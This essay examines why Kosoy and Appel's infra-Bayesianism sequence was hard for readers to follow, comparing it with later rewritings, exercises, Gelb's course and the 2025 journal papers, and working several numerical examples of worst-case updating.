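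The posts do give some indication of their purpose. The opening post outlines the results of the third, and the third begins by naming the two requirements it will meet. But a reader who had seen this outline could still lose track of how a particular condition contributed to the result.

Even a careful reader could misunderstand what was new in the sequence. Someone who summarized research for an alignment newsletter wrote that Kosoy's podcast interview had finally helped them understand the sequence well enough to cover it. In their draft, they described the theory's contribution as a decision procedure for uncertainty without probabilities. Kosoy replied that such procedures already existed. The contribution was to combine them with the theory of reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns from rewards over time, and to apply the result to other questions, such as problems with predictors.

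### Twenty posts of proofs

The contents page, *Infra-Bayesianism*, lists 15 proof posts but leaves out five more that belong to "The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs". The full count is 20:

| Main post | Proof posts |
|---|---|
| "Basic Inframeasure Theory" | 2 |
| "Belief Functions And Decision Theory" | 3 |
| "Less Basic Inframeasure Theory" | 8 |
| "Inframeasures and Domain Theory" | 2 |
| "The Many Faces of Infra-Beliefs" | 5 |

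Kosoy and Appel warn readers of "Basic Inframeasure Theory" that its proofs are hard. They describe the proofs for "Belief Functions And Decision Theory" as inessential to read and "quite difficult". Skipping them is sensible for someone who only wants to know the theory's claims. The third post includes a theorem that an agent's full belief function can be recovered from its values on policies that cover only a finite time. The theorem takes a few lines to state, but proving it requires checking almost a dozen conditions, some of which need proof sketches of their own.

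The arrangement is worse for someone who wants to use the method, because the reasons for some conditions are in the proofs. For example, one condition limits the size of the a-measures that matter for the worst case, and the post's main reason for it is that it makes the proofs much nicer. A reader who skips the proofs has to take the condition on trust and can't tell whether a new problem needs it.

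Journal papers also put long proofs in appendices, but an appendix is usually in the same file as the definitions. The proof of the theorem about finite policies relies on at least nine numbered lemmas. A reader has to keep one post open for the definitions, another for the lemmas and a third for the proof. Searching one page will not find a symbol defined on another.

### One update in numbers

The first three posts contain few numerical examples:

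| Post | Numbered definitions | Examples with numbers | Update worked in numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opening post | 0 | The coin example; two distributions that give an observation probabilities of 0.5 and 0.01 | The coin example, without rescaling |
| "Basic Inframeasure Theory" | 14 | Three utilities, each reduced by 0.4 to illustrate normalization | None |
| "Belief Functions And Decision Theory" | 33 | Transparent Newcomb | None |

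Only the coin example and Transparent Newcomb compare policies by their payoffs, and none of the examples takes an update through to the final rescaling. The third post also names several well-known decision problems that the theory can handle, but doesn't calculate the answers.

The reader who could not see where the definitions were heading asked for this kind of example. They proposed estimating a train's position on a straight track from noisy measurements, starting with three normal distributions, N(0, 1), N(1, 10) and N(4, 6). They asked whether the theory would update a measure for each one, and whether the authors had a worked update for some concrete prior and observation. If not, they asked for a suitable toy problem to try.

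One of the authors replied that they weren't sure they had understood the question. They explained that the infra-Bayesian update differs from updating every distribution in the set, and that updating a credal set generally produces something that is not a credal set. The warning was correct and useful, but it included no numbers, and in October 2026 the thread still had no worked calculation.

The train problem was hard to answer partly because it didn't specify the rewards. A Bayesian can update on a measurement without knowing what the estimate is for, but an infra-Bayesian also needs to know the rewards, including what the agent would have received if it had observed something else.

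Suppose, then, that a signal lights up if the train has passed position 2, and that the agent gets 0.5 if it stays dark. If it lights up, the agent can take a certain 0.3 or a bet that pays 1 if the train has also passed position 4. Reading the second number in each distribution as its variance, the values after the signal lights up, before rescaling, are:

| | N(0, 1) | N(1, 10) | N(4, 6) | Worst case |
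|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scale: chance that the signal lights up | 0.02 | 0.38 | 0.79 | |
| b: value from the signal staying dark | 0.49 | 0.31 | 0.10 | |
| Take the certain 0.3 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.34 | 0.34 |
| Take the bet | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 |

The agent takes the bet. If it had updated each distribution separately, it would have taken the certain 0.3, because under N(0, 1) a train that has passed position 2 has only about a 0.1% chance of having passed position 4. But N(0, 1) gave the signal only a 2% chance of lighting up. Separate updating ignores this, so the choice depends on the distribution that predicted the signal worst. An example like this would have shown the reader what the author's warning meant.

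### Exercises and a promised textbook

Kosoy and Appel offered other ways to learn the material, including a group reading on a chat server. Readers had to send a private message to join, so the discussion was little help to anyone who found the posts later.

The next substitute was a set of exercises, published on 1 September 2022, in which readers reinvent the basic theory. In *Infra-Exercises, Part 1*, Diffractor, Parker and Garrod (2022) acknowledged that people found the existing posts "quite a formidable body of work to chew through". They thought the posts were probably not the best way to learn the theory well enough to write proofs and apply it to other problems.

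This helps people who already know how to write a proof. A commenter on *Infra-Exercises, Part 1* pointed out that readers who don't might get hopelessly stuck, or believe they had proved something when they hadn't, and suggested linking to a guide on how to prove things.

Research on teaching also suggests that beginners need worked solutions as well as problems. *The Use of Worked Examples as a Substitute for Problem Solving in Learning Algebra* (Sweller and Cooper, 1985) compared students who solved every practice problem with students who studied a worked solution before each problem they solved. The second group spent less time practicing and later solved similar problems faster and with fewer errors, but had no such advantage on problems of a different kind. *A Meta-analysis of the Worked Examples Effect on Mathematics Performance* (Barbieri, Miller-Cotto, Clerjuste and colleagues,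 2023) combined 55 studies and found that worked examples raised performance by an average of 0.48 standard deviations, enough to move an average student to about the 68th percentile.

These studies tested students on ordinary school and college mathematics, so the effect may differ in size for adults reading original research. But they support the reader who asked for one worked update, and they cast some doubt on relying mainly on exercises.

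The "living textbook" that Appel had planned doesn't seem to have appeared. *Infra-Bayesianism* lists neither a textbook nor a second part of the exercises.

### Answers in the comments

The best defense of forum publication is that it is fast, free and open to questions. Readers could challenge the theory while its inventors were still developing it, and they often got long, careful answers. For example, one reader worried that an agent planning against Murphy would destroy resources to keep Murphy from using them. An author replied with a general calculation comparing the hypothesis that the world is normal with the hypothesis that the worst possible harm grows with the energy available.

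Suppose the normal hypothesis has a weight of 0.9, and burning energy loses the agent 0.3 under it. The other hypothesis has a weight of 0.1, and burning energy gains the agent 0.5 under it. The expected loss is 0.27 and the expected gain is only 0.05, so the agent doesn't burn the energy. The author also urged readers to stop thinking of Murphy as a being and work with the equations, in which "Murphy" just means taking the minimum.

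Some of these answers belonged in the posts. The opening post gives little argument for worst-case reasoning. It says that because the agent has no probabilities for the environments in a set, "we might as well go with the maximin policy", and that any guarantees will be lower bounds on expected utility. Several readers asked for a better reason. The newsletter writer suggested that best-case reasoning might work equally well if a wrong prediction brought an infinite penalty instead of an infinite reward, and Kosoy agreed this would produce the same behavior in Newcomb's problem.

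So problems with predictors can't be what justifies planning for the worst case. Kosoy's reason was that if an agent can learn a class of hypotheses and one of them is true, worst-case reasoning guarantees that the agent will eventually get at least the utility that hypothesis promises. Best-case reasoning offers no comparable guarantee. Kosoy also mentioned an unpublished theorem that strengthens the case. Under mild assumptions, given a list of increasingly strict demands on a policy, there is an infra-Bayesian hypothesis for which the best policy meets the strictest demand possible. Someone who read only the posts would miss both the argument and the theorem.

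A commenter on Demski's job advertisement said that forum posts don't lend themselves to incremental improvement. The infra-Bayesian posts only partly support this. Appel rewrote the section on updating in *Basic Inframeasure Theory* because the original motivation was too complicated, and the authors removed a faulty definition from the same post. But the argument for worst-case reasoning stayed in the comments, and some much smaller corrections were never made, such as adding the apostrophe that a reader noticed was missing from "Lets ponder" in *Belief Functions And Decision Theory*.

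## What later rewritings and journal papers show

Several people have re-explained infra-Bayesianism since the original sequence appeared. Some left out the mathematics, one author replaced the notation, and Brittany Gelb taught a smaller version of the theory. Kosoy and Appel themselves wrote papers for machine learning specialists. Each version is a rough test of one explanation for the original difficulty. If readers gave up because of the notation, for example, better notation should have helped them. But nobody seems to have compared how similar readers do with two different versions, and most versions changed several things at once.

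### A prize for a game-theory explanation

In March 2023, the alignment researcher John Wentworth posted *$500 Bounty/Contest*, which offered a prize for explaining infra-Bayesianism in the language of game theory. He suspected that the theory was simpler than it looked. His best guess was that an infra-Bayesian agent is an ordinary Bayesian that imagines an adversary controlling everything it wants a worst-case guarantee about. The agent and the adversary would be playing a two-player zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss. Wentworth complained that the existing write-ups rederived a lot of game theory in "unnecessarily-abstract language" without mentioning game theory.

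Wentworth was right about single decisions. Kosoy wrote in the 2024 preprint of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that choosing against a credal set has the same mathematical structure as a zero-sum game. The coin example from the opening post is such a game. Murphy picks COPY or REVERSE HEADS, and the agent picks one of four policies without seeing Murphy's choice.

Wentworth also used game theory to explain that the theory's sets are convex because an adversary can choose at random. If Murphy picks each environment half the time, always saying "tails" and matching the coin are worth 0.625 each, and the other two policies are worth 0.375 each. The agent therefore can't expect more than 0.625.

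Results from game theory don't always carry over, though, because Kosoy and Appel's agents can't randomize. If both players can randomize, the coin game is worth 0.625 no matter who commits first. An agent that can't randomize can guarantee only 0.5 if Murphy knows its policy, but 0.625 if Murphy has to commit first.

Game theory doesn't remove the need for an update rule either. After the coin lands heads, the agent still doesn't know which environment Murphy picked, so it can't solve the rest of the game as a separate game. It has to go back to the full table of policies, or carry forward what it needs from that table, which is what a-measures do. A translation into game theory would therefore have made the basic idea more familiar, but infra-Bayesianism's most complicated part would still have needed explaining.

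Other readers raised the prize to $1,480. Wentworth counted his own three-paragraph sample as an entry, so that he would pay only for something that improved on it. In May 2023 he announced that no entry had done exactly what he asked, but he paid David Matolcsi $1,110, or 75% of the prize, for a non-technical explanation of the basics.

Wentworth called it the best conceptual explanation he had seen, and the only introduction that used a significantly different conceptual language from the original. After reading it, he felt he had a decent intuitive idea of what the theory did and didn't do, and roughly why. It contained no mathematics, and he thought its main gap was that it didn't connect the concepts to the mathematics.

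This is good evidence that the original presentation had kept at least one capable reader from understanding the central idea. It is weaker evidence about the rest of the theory, because Wentworth's guess before the contest was already mostly correct and he didn't report that he could follow the technical posts afterward. Matolcsi's case shows that someone can understand the basics well without understanding the details. He explained the basics well enough to win most of the prize, only two months after writing that he had not come close to understanding infra-Bayesianism in real detail.

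Matolcsi's explanation let readers discuss the theory with him. He told them he didn't know how much computation it would need, but doubted that it was very tractable. He was fairly sure that nobody could lead an infra-Bayesian agent through a chain of bets that left it worse off, because the agent can refuse both sides of a bet. He also explained convexity without formulas. If Murphy may choose a chance of rain of either 0.2 or 0.6, allowing every chance in between makes no difference, because the worst case is still 0.2 for a buyer and 0.6 for a seller.

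### An interview and a summary

Rohin Shah wrote the newsletter summary that Kosoy corrected. He said that he had finally understood the sequence well enough to summarize it, thanks to Filan's March 2021 podcast interview with Kosoy. The word "finally" suggests that he had tried to understand the posts before.

Shah's draft is about 15 paragraphs long and gets as far as the update rule. Shah describes a-measures without using the name, interprets the scale as how much the agent cares about a hypothesis, and gives the reason for adding b. The draft leaves out sa-measures, functional analysis and all seven numbered conditions.

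So a-measures could be explained in ordinary prose, even to readers of a general newsletter. But Shah also wrote that he didn't yet understand the theory that well, and his draft misstated what was new about it. His experience also doesn't show that an interview alone is enough, because he may have learned the definitions from the posts and the reasons for them from Kosoy.

### New notation, same prerequisites

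On 1 August 2023, a forum author posted a "redistillation" of the sequence, a 28-page PDF of about 12,000 words. The author described it as the kind of first draft that might have served as a minimal entry for Wentworth's prize. It was the most direct attempt to fix the sequence's notation, which the author called frequently unclear, unintuitive or missing. The author thought people who had not read the original closely were better off because they would have less to unlearn, and promised a dictionary between the old and new notation.

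Besides notation, the author blamed philosophical tangles and mathematics that became denser as the theory went on. Readers of the rewriting still needed some decision theory, linear algebra, basic topology and a little measure theory.

Even with its new notation, this rewriting was too hard for the commenter who knew some linear algebra, no measure theory, and no topology beyond the definition of an open set. They asked whether they had to learn measure theory and topology in full generality first.

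The same reader had nearly worked out the theory anyway. They guessed that an agent keeps a convex set of distributions, discards any that its observations rule out, and plans for the worst of the rest. They suspected that this was wrong but didn't know why. Like updating each distribution separately, the guess doesn't account for how badly some distributions predicted the observation. Explaining this takes arithmetic but no topology, so the reader's missing prerequisites were more of an obstacle to reading the text than to understanding this point.

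Another commenter wanted a single page, because few people would start on 12,000 words of mathematics without knowing what the theory was supposed to achieve. A third wrote a short pitch for the theory, using the example of someone who is at least 10% confident that it will rain tomorrow and at least 75% confident that it won't, and has no opinion about anything in between. This correctly describes a credal set in which the chance of rain lies between 0.1 and 0.25.

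Part of the discussion was about a fact from measure theory that nobody needs in order to understand planning for the worst case. The author had said that readers were well prepared if they knew why no reasonable system of measurable sets can include every subset of an interval. Someone asked what this meant. The first person to answer divided the interval into uncountably many sets and added up their measures, but the rule for adding measures covers only countably many sets. Another reader noticed the problem, and the two discussed how to repair the argument.

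The redistillation provides little evidence about readers who did have the prerequisites. A fair test of the notation would need people who knew topology and measure theory, had given up on the original, and then tried the new version, but no such person seems to have commented. The new version was also soon out of date. When a commenter urged the author to write an explanation in very simple words, the author doubted that this still made sense, because the theory's foundations had since changed.

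### Gelb's smaller theory

Gelb took a different approach in 2025 by reducing the theory a newcomer has to learn. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* has five parts. The first gives the motivation, and the second covers ordinary reinforcement learning. The third and fourth develop the theory using only credal sets. The fifth introduces more general objects, which Gelb calls contributions and supracontributions, and uses them for problems with predictors.

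A reader can read most of Gelb's sequence without meeting a-measures, sa-measures or the seven conditions on an infradistribution. Gelb also replaces the 2020 belief functions with "causal laws", which assign each policy a credal set instead of a set of a-measures.

Gelb illustrates this with two environments and a policy that starts with a particular action. After that action, the first environment produces outcome 0 with probability 1/12, and the second always produces it. The law therefore returns every probability of outcome 0 from 1/12 to 1. If outcome 0 has a loss of 1 and the other outcome has a loss of 0, the worst-case expected loss is 1. If the losses are swapped, it is 11/12. Gelb works with losses, so the agent minimizes its greatest expected loss, which is the maximin rule with the signs reversed.

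Gelb still needs topology despite the reduced scope, because the agent's history can go on forever and Gelb has to define when two infinite histories are close. The distance between them is a fixed number below 1, raised to the power of the time at which they first differ. If the number is 0.9, histories that first differ at step 10 are about 0.35 apart, and those that first differ at step 50 are about 0.005 apart. Gelb's third part also uses product topologies and a distance between sets of distributions. The reader who knew only what an open set was would probably have had trouble here too.

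Two results appear in both Gelb's sequence and the original, so the two treatments can be compared unusually closely. One result is that a best policy exists. Gelb proves it for credal sets, as a special case of a 2020 theorem whose hypotheses had to meet a long list of conditions. Gelb's proof is no shorter than Kosoy and Appel's. It follows the same three phases but expands them into separate lemmas, each with its own short proof. However, a reader has fewer definitions to learn before the theorem makes sense.

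The other result concerns learning. Suppose some policy can eventually do well under every law in a list. An agent that gives each law some weight and picks the policy with the best weighted average will also do well under every law. The main reason is that a small average regret limits the regret under each law. If a law has a weight of 0.01 and the agent's average regret is below 0.0001, the agent's regret under that law must be below 0.01. Gelb presents this as a counterpart of a classical theorem from the previous part, so a reader has already seen the argument in a simpler setting.

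Gelb's outline of the smaller theory lists neither an update rule for infradistributions nor dynamic consistency, the property that first led Kosoy and Appel to a-measures. An agent that chooses a complete policy at the start doesn't need to update, so the omission is reasonable for a course on learning. But readers who want the general update rule, the proof that the two definitions of an infradistribution agree, or the extension to non-compact spaces still need the older posts.

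One reader of Gelb's third part noticed that Gelb had described the set of policies as a subset of a larger space when it should have been a quotient, in which policies that behave identically count as one. Another thought the definition of regret was complicated because it had three levels, with probabilities over sets of distributions. This reader asked why an agent that can't assign probabilities within a set should be able to assign them to the sets themselves.

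The answer was that an agent could start with a detailed hypothesis it can't compute and replace it with a vaguer law it can. For example, it might replace an exact simulation of the weather with the claim that the chance of rain is between 0.2 and 0.6. The law is then given the weight of the original hypothesis. People had asked similar questions in 2020, but this reader could state exactly which level of the definition seemed odd.

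These readers evidently followed the text closely, but they are few and seem to have been mathematically trained, so they may have followed the original as well. Their comments don't show that Gelb reached the people who gave up in 2020.

### From a thesis to a journal

With the bandit paper, Kosoy changed both the form of publication and the intended readers. The preprint of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, dated 10 May 2024, is a master's thesis from the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. Kosoy submitted a shorter version to the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* that November and revised it in April 2025. The version published in July added the subtitle "Representing Irreducible Uncertainty as a Zero-Sum Game". Wentworth had asked for a translation into game theory two years earlier, and Kosoy was now using the game to introduce the subject.

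| | Thesis, 2024 | Journal article, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Length | At least 167 pages | 75 pages |
| First practical application | Page 17 | Page 2 |
| Formal setting begins | Page 23 | Page 5 |
| Introduction to bandits, games and imprecise probability | 12 pages | A short discussion of related work |
| Proofs that some losses are unavoidable | Included | Left to the thesis |

Both versions avoid the vocabulary of the original sequence. The 19 pages of the article before the appendices do not use the terms "infradistribution", "belief function" or "Murphy". Kosoy writes "credal set" and "lower prevision", calls the opponent "nature" or "the adversary", and cites a standard introduction to imprecise probability. A specialist can look up all these terms elsewhere. On the forum, Kosoy announced the same thesis under the title "Linear infra-Bayesian Bandits", so the choice of words depended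 on the audience.

The examples come much earlier than in the 2020 posts. The article opens with a city that has to set its traffic lights each day without knowing how drivers will respond. Kosoy then reduces this to three roads: one to the beach, one to the cinema, and a third that crosses both. The learner can discover only the total number of leisure trips.

Kosoy gives a formula for the waiting time, which makes the example easy to work through. A driver meets a red light with a probability equal to the fraction of time it is red, and then waits for half its duration on average. Suppose there are 600 leisure trips and 500 trips on the crossing road. One plan makes every light red for 30 seconds and green for 30. Another favors the beach road, with 40 seconds of green and 20 of red, and does the reverse on the cinema road. The total waiting times in seconds are:

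| Plan | Everyone goes to the beach | Everyone goes to the cinema | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal lights | 12,000 | 12,000 | 12,000 |
| Favor the beach road | 10,333 | 16,333 | 16,333 |

Equal lights are the better choice in the worst case. Before the first formal definition, the example shows what the set of distributions is for, why the agent doesn't average over it, and which quantities the agent can still learn.

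Kosoy's other main example is a doctor who adjusts a patient's medicines every month. Studies have partly worked out how two of the patient's three symptoms depend on the doses, leaving a few unknown constants for each patient. The third symptom may depend on the patient's history in ways that nobody understands. The doctor can learn the constants but has to plan for the worst behavior of the third symptom. The main examples in the 2020 posts, by contrast, are abstract puzzles about coins and predictors.

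The thesis already contains both examples in almost the same words, so the journal's reviewers can't have prompted them. The thesis adviser, Shai Shalev-Shwartz, more likely did. In the acknowledgments of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy thanks Shalev-Shwartz for "emphasizing the need for examples". Another researcher read drafts and suggested improvements to the first two sections, and Appel and Marcus Ogren found errors. Kosoy therefore had an experienced academic who could say what a newcomer was missing, whereas the forum posts had draft readers but no adviser.

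The thesis may be the better text for some newcomers because it explains credal sets with the Ellsberg paradox, which the journal article omits. One urn contains 50 red and 50 black balls. Another contains 100 red and black balls in unknown proportions. People will usually pay less for a bet on the second urn, whichever color they bet on. A Bayesian can't do this. If each bet pays $100, the Bayesian's prices for red and black must add up to $100, so they can't both be below $50. An agent who believes only that the chance of red is between 0.4 and 0.6 would pay $40 for either bet. This example is probably the shortest convincing reason for using sets of probabilities. Readers who gave up on the sequence would have needed it more than a bandit specialist.

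The article also does more to connect the work to earlier research. Kosoy compares the main result with several other guarantees and says which settings are broader. For example, work by Tian and colleagues covers games in which past moves change the current situation, which Kosoy's bandits don't allow. But their bound grows as the number of rounds to the power 2/3, while Kosoy's grows roughly as the square root. Ignoring other factors, that is 10,000 compared with 1,000 after a million rounds. A specialist can see from the comparison what is new, which Shah had found hard to work out from the sequence.

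The proofs are in appendices in the same file. The longest one starts with an outline in which Kosoy explains in words how the algorithm gradually narrows down the hypotheses. Readers who only want the argument can stop there, before Kosoy proves each step. The proofs for the two technical posts of August 2020 were also separate from the main text, but they were spread across five more posts.

The article is still hard to read. The main theorem depends on four assumptions, several vector spaces, and two quantities, R and S, that take a page to define. Kosoy acknowledges that these quantities may seem complicated. As in 2020, some assumptions are there to make a proof work. One limits the shape of the credal sets, and Kosoy immediately says its only purpose is to make the regret bound much easier to derive. In the sequence, readers often had to wait longer to learn why a condition was there.

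### Reasons before definitions

"Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making", by Appel and Kosoy, appeared in the proceedings of the 2025 Conference on Learning Theory, a leading venue for mathematical work on machine learning. Forum readers knew it as "Infra-Bayesian Decision-Estimation Theory". The forum announcement, from April 2025, gives the official title and has nearly the same abstract as the paper.

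Here again the forum title uses the theory's name, while the official title uses words that specialists already know. "Robust" means that each hypothesis allows a set of distributions. Appel and Kosoy start with three ways earlier researchers had weakened the assumption of realizability and explain what each fails to cover. They then give examples of a household robot, a self-driving car and an investment portfolio. The robot can predict how objects move but not how people will behave, especially if they react to what it did before.

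The order of explanation differs most clearly from that of the 2020 posts in the definition of the distance between two sets of distributions. The purpose of the distance comes first. If a hypothesis allows everything the agent believes possible, it could have produced whatever the agent expects to see, so the distance from the belief to the hypothesis should be zero, even if the hypothesis also allows other things. The definition comes next. The distance is the largest gap between any distribution in the first set and the one nearest to it in the second.

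Suppose the agent believes that the chance of rain is between 0.5 and 0.6, and a hypothesis allows anything from 0.2 to 0.6. If distance is measured as the difference in probability, the distance from the belief to the hypothesis is 0. The distance from the hypothesis to the belief is 0.3, because 0.2 is 0.3 away from 0.5, the nearest chance that the agent considers possible. A reader who has seen the reason for this asymmetry first will expect it. A reader of "Belief Functions And Decision Theory" had complained of not knowing where the definitions were heading.

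Forum responses were mixed. One reader, who professed to be terrible at abstract thinking, tried to restate the paper as a story about a trading firm that predicts stock prices. The firm's models bet against one another, and their bets determine a combined forecast. One of the authors replied that this was roughly on the right track and corrected four points. The reader had wrongly limited the number of hidden states, overlooked how the prices stop any model from winning without limit, and treated the forecast as if the unseen world were hostile. The story also covered only how the agent forms predictions, not how it chooses actions.

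This was a substantial, partly correct account from someone who didn't claim to be good at the subject. According to the announcement, readers needed no earlier knowledge of infra-Bayesianism, but another commenter still asked for more explanation for less mathematically able people. The author told them to read the paper, because its first 13 pages explained all the results and the rest was proofs.

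Standard vocabulary has not produced a single vocabulary, either. The same ideas have different names in different versions:

| Idea | 2020 posts | Gelb | Kosoy's bandit paper | Appel and Kosoy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A closed convex set of distributions | Crisp infradistribution | Credal set | Credal set | Imprecise belief |
| A hypothesis that assigns such sets | Belief function | Crisp causal law | Hypothesis | Model |
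| The decision rule | Maximin | Minimax | Maximin | Maximin |

Readers who move between texts still have to translate the terminology. But the meanings of the newer terms are easier to guess from ordinary English, and each text defines the few it uses.

### A paper from outside the original pair

By 2026, other people had learned enough of the theory to turn it into a working program. The reinforcement-learning paper by Aryal and colleagues has 15 authors, none of them Kosoy or Appel. One is an independent researcher, and the rest come from universities in several countries. None lists the institutions that Kosoy and Appel gave in 2025. They worked through SPAR, a mentoring program for AI safety research, with Paul Rapoport of the University of Chicago as their mentor. A workshop at a 2026 reinforcement-learning conference accepted the paper.

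This is stronger evidence of uptake than a favorable comment, because writing a program that uses the update rule requires understanding the rule exactly. The authors also kept a-measures, which Kosoy's bandit paper avoids, and cited both the 2020 posts and Gelb's newer introduction for them. A group with a mentor could evidently use the old posts, and still needed them for facts that Gelb's account of credal sets doesn't cover.

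Their own explanation is much shorter than the one in the sequence. It fits the basic objects and the update rule into about two pages by allowing only finitely many outcomes and no negative measures. It also spells out "a-measure" as "affine measure". General infradistributions use signed affine measures, so the "sa" in "sa-measure", which the 2020 definition left unexplained, presumably stands for "signed affine".

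The authors introduce the worst-case rule with two slot machines. The first pays out with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second between 0.4 and 0.8. These probabilities can change every round, possibly because of an adversary. The infra-Bayesian agent picks the second machine because it guarantees an average of at least 0.4, compared with 0.3 for the first. They point out that a Bayesian with equal confidence in every allowed pair of probabilities would make the same choice. But the Bayesian needs a prior first, and other priors would favor the first machine.

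The paper doesn't report how long the group took to learn the theory, or how much Rapoport had to explain. The lack of shared authors or institutions also doesn't prove that the group had no contact with Kosoy or Appel.

### Easier problems and different readers

The journal papers are easier to read partly because they address easier problems. Kosoy's bandit problem has no built-in memory of earlier rounds, and neither 2025 paper needs infradistributions more general than credal sets. The papers can therefore leave out a-measures, the Nirvana trick and the general update rule. A journal paper on Kosoy and Appel's full 2020 theory would have needed all three, and might have been almost as hard to read as the posts.

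By 2024 the authors had also spent several more years on the theory, answered readers' questions, and seen which parts they could do without. A journal article written in August 2020 would not have had this advantage. A forum post written in 2025 could have used the same examples and terms, as Gelb's sequence partly shows.

The two kinds of text also had different readers. A specialist in bandits already knows what regret is and why a bound that grows as the square root of the number of rounds is useful. Many forum readers had to learn this along with the new theory. Specialists may have found the 2025 papers clear for reasons that wouldn't help anyone else, and they have left little public record of what they thought. No referee reports for the two papers seem to be public, so we can't tell whether reviewers found the first drafts hard to read or which changes they requested.

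## Whether readers stopped for lack of results

Some readers may have been able to learn infra-Bayesianism but doubted that it would be worth the effort. David Matolcsi made the fullest case for this doubt in his February 2023 review.

### What Matolcsi expected and what he found

Matolcsi had seen posts that opened with deep problems and then turned into an "imposing wall of mathematical formulas". He assumed that the formulas solved a large part of those problems, but he found definitions, groundwork and some conjectures. He could rarely point to a good property proved for infra-Bayesian agents but not for AIXI, Marcus Hutter's model of an ideal Bayesian agent. AIXI considers every environment a computer program could produce and gives more weight to those with shorter programs.

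He then went through AIXI's weaknesses. AIXI learns extremely slowly, and no computer can calculate its prior. No one had yet tried to fix either fault with infra-Bayesianism. He thought AIXI's most serious weakness was its handling of traps, which are actions that do irreversible harm, so an agent can't safely learn about them by trying them. Infra-Bayesianism wasn't designed for traps either. It seemed to improve on classical theory when no hypothesis matches the world exactly, but he couldn't tell by how much. He was clearly pleased only with its treatment of problems involving predictors.

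His strongest objection was to infra-Bayesian physicalism, in which an agent values the universe according to which computations it runs. The mathematics doesn't allow the agent to give any computation a negative value. If the agent could get an ice cream by creating a hell, it would do so, because the torment wouldn't reduce the value it gained from the ice cream. The best answer he had heard was that the universe is probably finite, so a hell takes up room that could hold something better. This didn't reassure him, and he considered the framework basically a failure.

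Matolcsi also doubted that a theory of ideal agents would help with real AI systems, which he expected to be far from ideal when they first became dangerous. He compared them to Napoleon, whose movements British generals would not have predicted any better by understanding the difference between Bayesian and infra-Bayesian optimization. Proving more theorems about ideal agents can't answer this objection.

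He therefore advised newcomers to pick a problem and try to solve it in their own way before studying infra-Bayesianism. He regretted not spending at least a few weeks doing so himself. As far as he could tell, the main reason to prefer infra-Bayesianism was Kosoy's hunch, and he thought Kosoy would agree that there was no strong evidence for it yet. Anyone who took this advice would put off reading the posts, however clear they were.

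But Matolcsi found Kosoy and Appel's output "actually pretty impressive", because the problems were hard and basically only two people had worked on them for a few years.

### Other readers who doubted the payoff

In a comment on Demski's job advertisement, a mathematician questioned whether the theory was worth the time and suggested that good pay might attract people who were undecided about the job. Doubt about the theory's value may have kept the mathematician from going back to the posts, but it doesn't explain why they had been hard to get into.

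Wentworth guessed that the theory was game theory in abstract language, which would also mean that someone who knew game theory might have little to learn from it. A commenter on *$500 Bounty/Contest* had heard from someone who had looked closely at infra-Bayesianism that it might not be very insightful. The commenter now expected it to be essentially game theory, but left open their offer of money for an explanation.

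The clearest example of a reader deciding not to go further is in the discussion of Matolcsi's review. A commenter objected to the infinite reward that the Nirvana trick gives for proving a predictor wrong. The worst-case rule then ignores those cases, so the commenter thought one might as well cross them out by hand. The theory seemed to give back only the answer that someone had put in. After a long reply from Kosoy, the commenter decided that their philosophical approaches were too different to justify studying the theory in depth, but still planned to finish reading someone else's summary.

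Demski's experience was the reverse. He valued the theory highly and still struggled with it, which a low expected payoff can't explain.

### Kosoy's reply on Newcomb-like games

Kosoy's reply to the commenter also described a result that classical theory lacks. It concerns games like Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take just an opaque box or both that box and a transparent one. In the version that Aryal and colleagues use, the transparent box always holds $1. The opaque box holds $10 if a predictor expected the agent to take only that box, and nothing otherwise.

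Kosoy asked what happens when an agent has to learn the rules of a game by playing it repeatedly, whereas philosophers usually assume that the agent already knows them. A classical learner can succeed in the original Newcomb problem, presumably because the prediction matches each actual choice, so taking one box brings $10 and taking both brings $1. But it doesn't always succeed in other repeated games of this kind.

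For example, suppose the predictor knows only how often the agent's policy takes one box. If the policy does so 90% of the time, the predictor fills the opaque box 90% of the time. Taking one box then earns $9 on average, and taking both earns $10. A learner that compares these averages will start taking both boxes more often. The predictor responds by filling the opaque box less often, but taking both still earns $1 more. The learner ends up earning $1 a round, although a policy of always taking one box would earn $10.

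An infra-Bayesian learner avoids this by comparing whole policies. According to Kosoy, it provably converges to the optimal reward in repeated Newcomb-like games that meet a condition called pseudocausality. Roughly, this condition means that what the agent would do in a situation can affect its reward only if that situation has at least a small chance of occurring.

Transparent Newcomb with a perfect predictor violates this condition, because the agent's reward can depend on what it would do with a full box that it never sees. Kosoy was inclined to think that a learner shouldn't be expected to succeed here. An agent that sees something impossible under a hypothesis has to discard that hypothesis, so it can't be relied on to keep following the plan that was best under it. The commenter expected more of learning agents, but Kosoy suspected that an impossibility theorem ruled this out.

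Kosoy's result is an advantage over classical learning, and it counts against the view that the theory had produced no results by 2023. But it describes what an ideal agent would achieve, and Kosoy acknowledged that this was a goal for algorithms, not an algorithm. A learner could reach the goal by blindly trying one policy after another, but Kosoy thought the point was to exploit regularities in the world. Matolcsi had already given the theory credit for these problems, so the result doesn't address his complaint about the others.

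The blog post *52. Why Infrabayesian Epistemics Should Permit Winning At Causally-Weird Decision Theory Puzzles* (2025) gives an informal argument for the advantage, but the blogger ends by doubting that the argument holds up. The blogger adds that other theories of imprecise probability, such as Dempster–Shafer theory, share the feature the argument relies on. This doesn't refute Kosoy's claim, because the doubts are about an informal sketch and not a proof.

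### The regret bounds of 2025 and 2026

Matolcsi hoped someone would write a follow-up in a year or two and ask whether there were more actual results. There are now several such results, most of them regret bounds.

In *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, Kosoy proved a bound for repeated choices in which each hypothesis places linear conditions on the average outcome. Leaving out constants, logarithms and a smaller term, the regret after N rounds is at most

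(R / S) × Z² × W^(5/6) × √N.

Z is the dimension of the space of hypotheses, W is the number of linear conditions, and R and S describe the problem's geometry. The bound doesn't depend on the number of available options, so it holds even if there are infinitely many. Kosoy also showed in the thesis version of *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* that some dependence on R and S is unavoidable.

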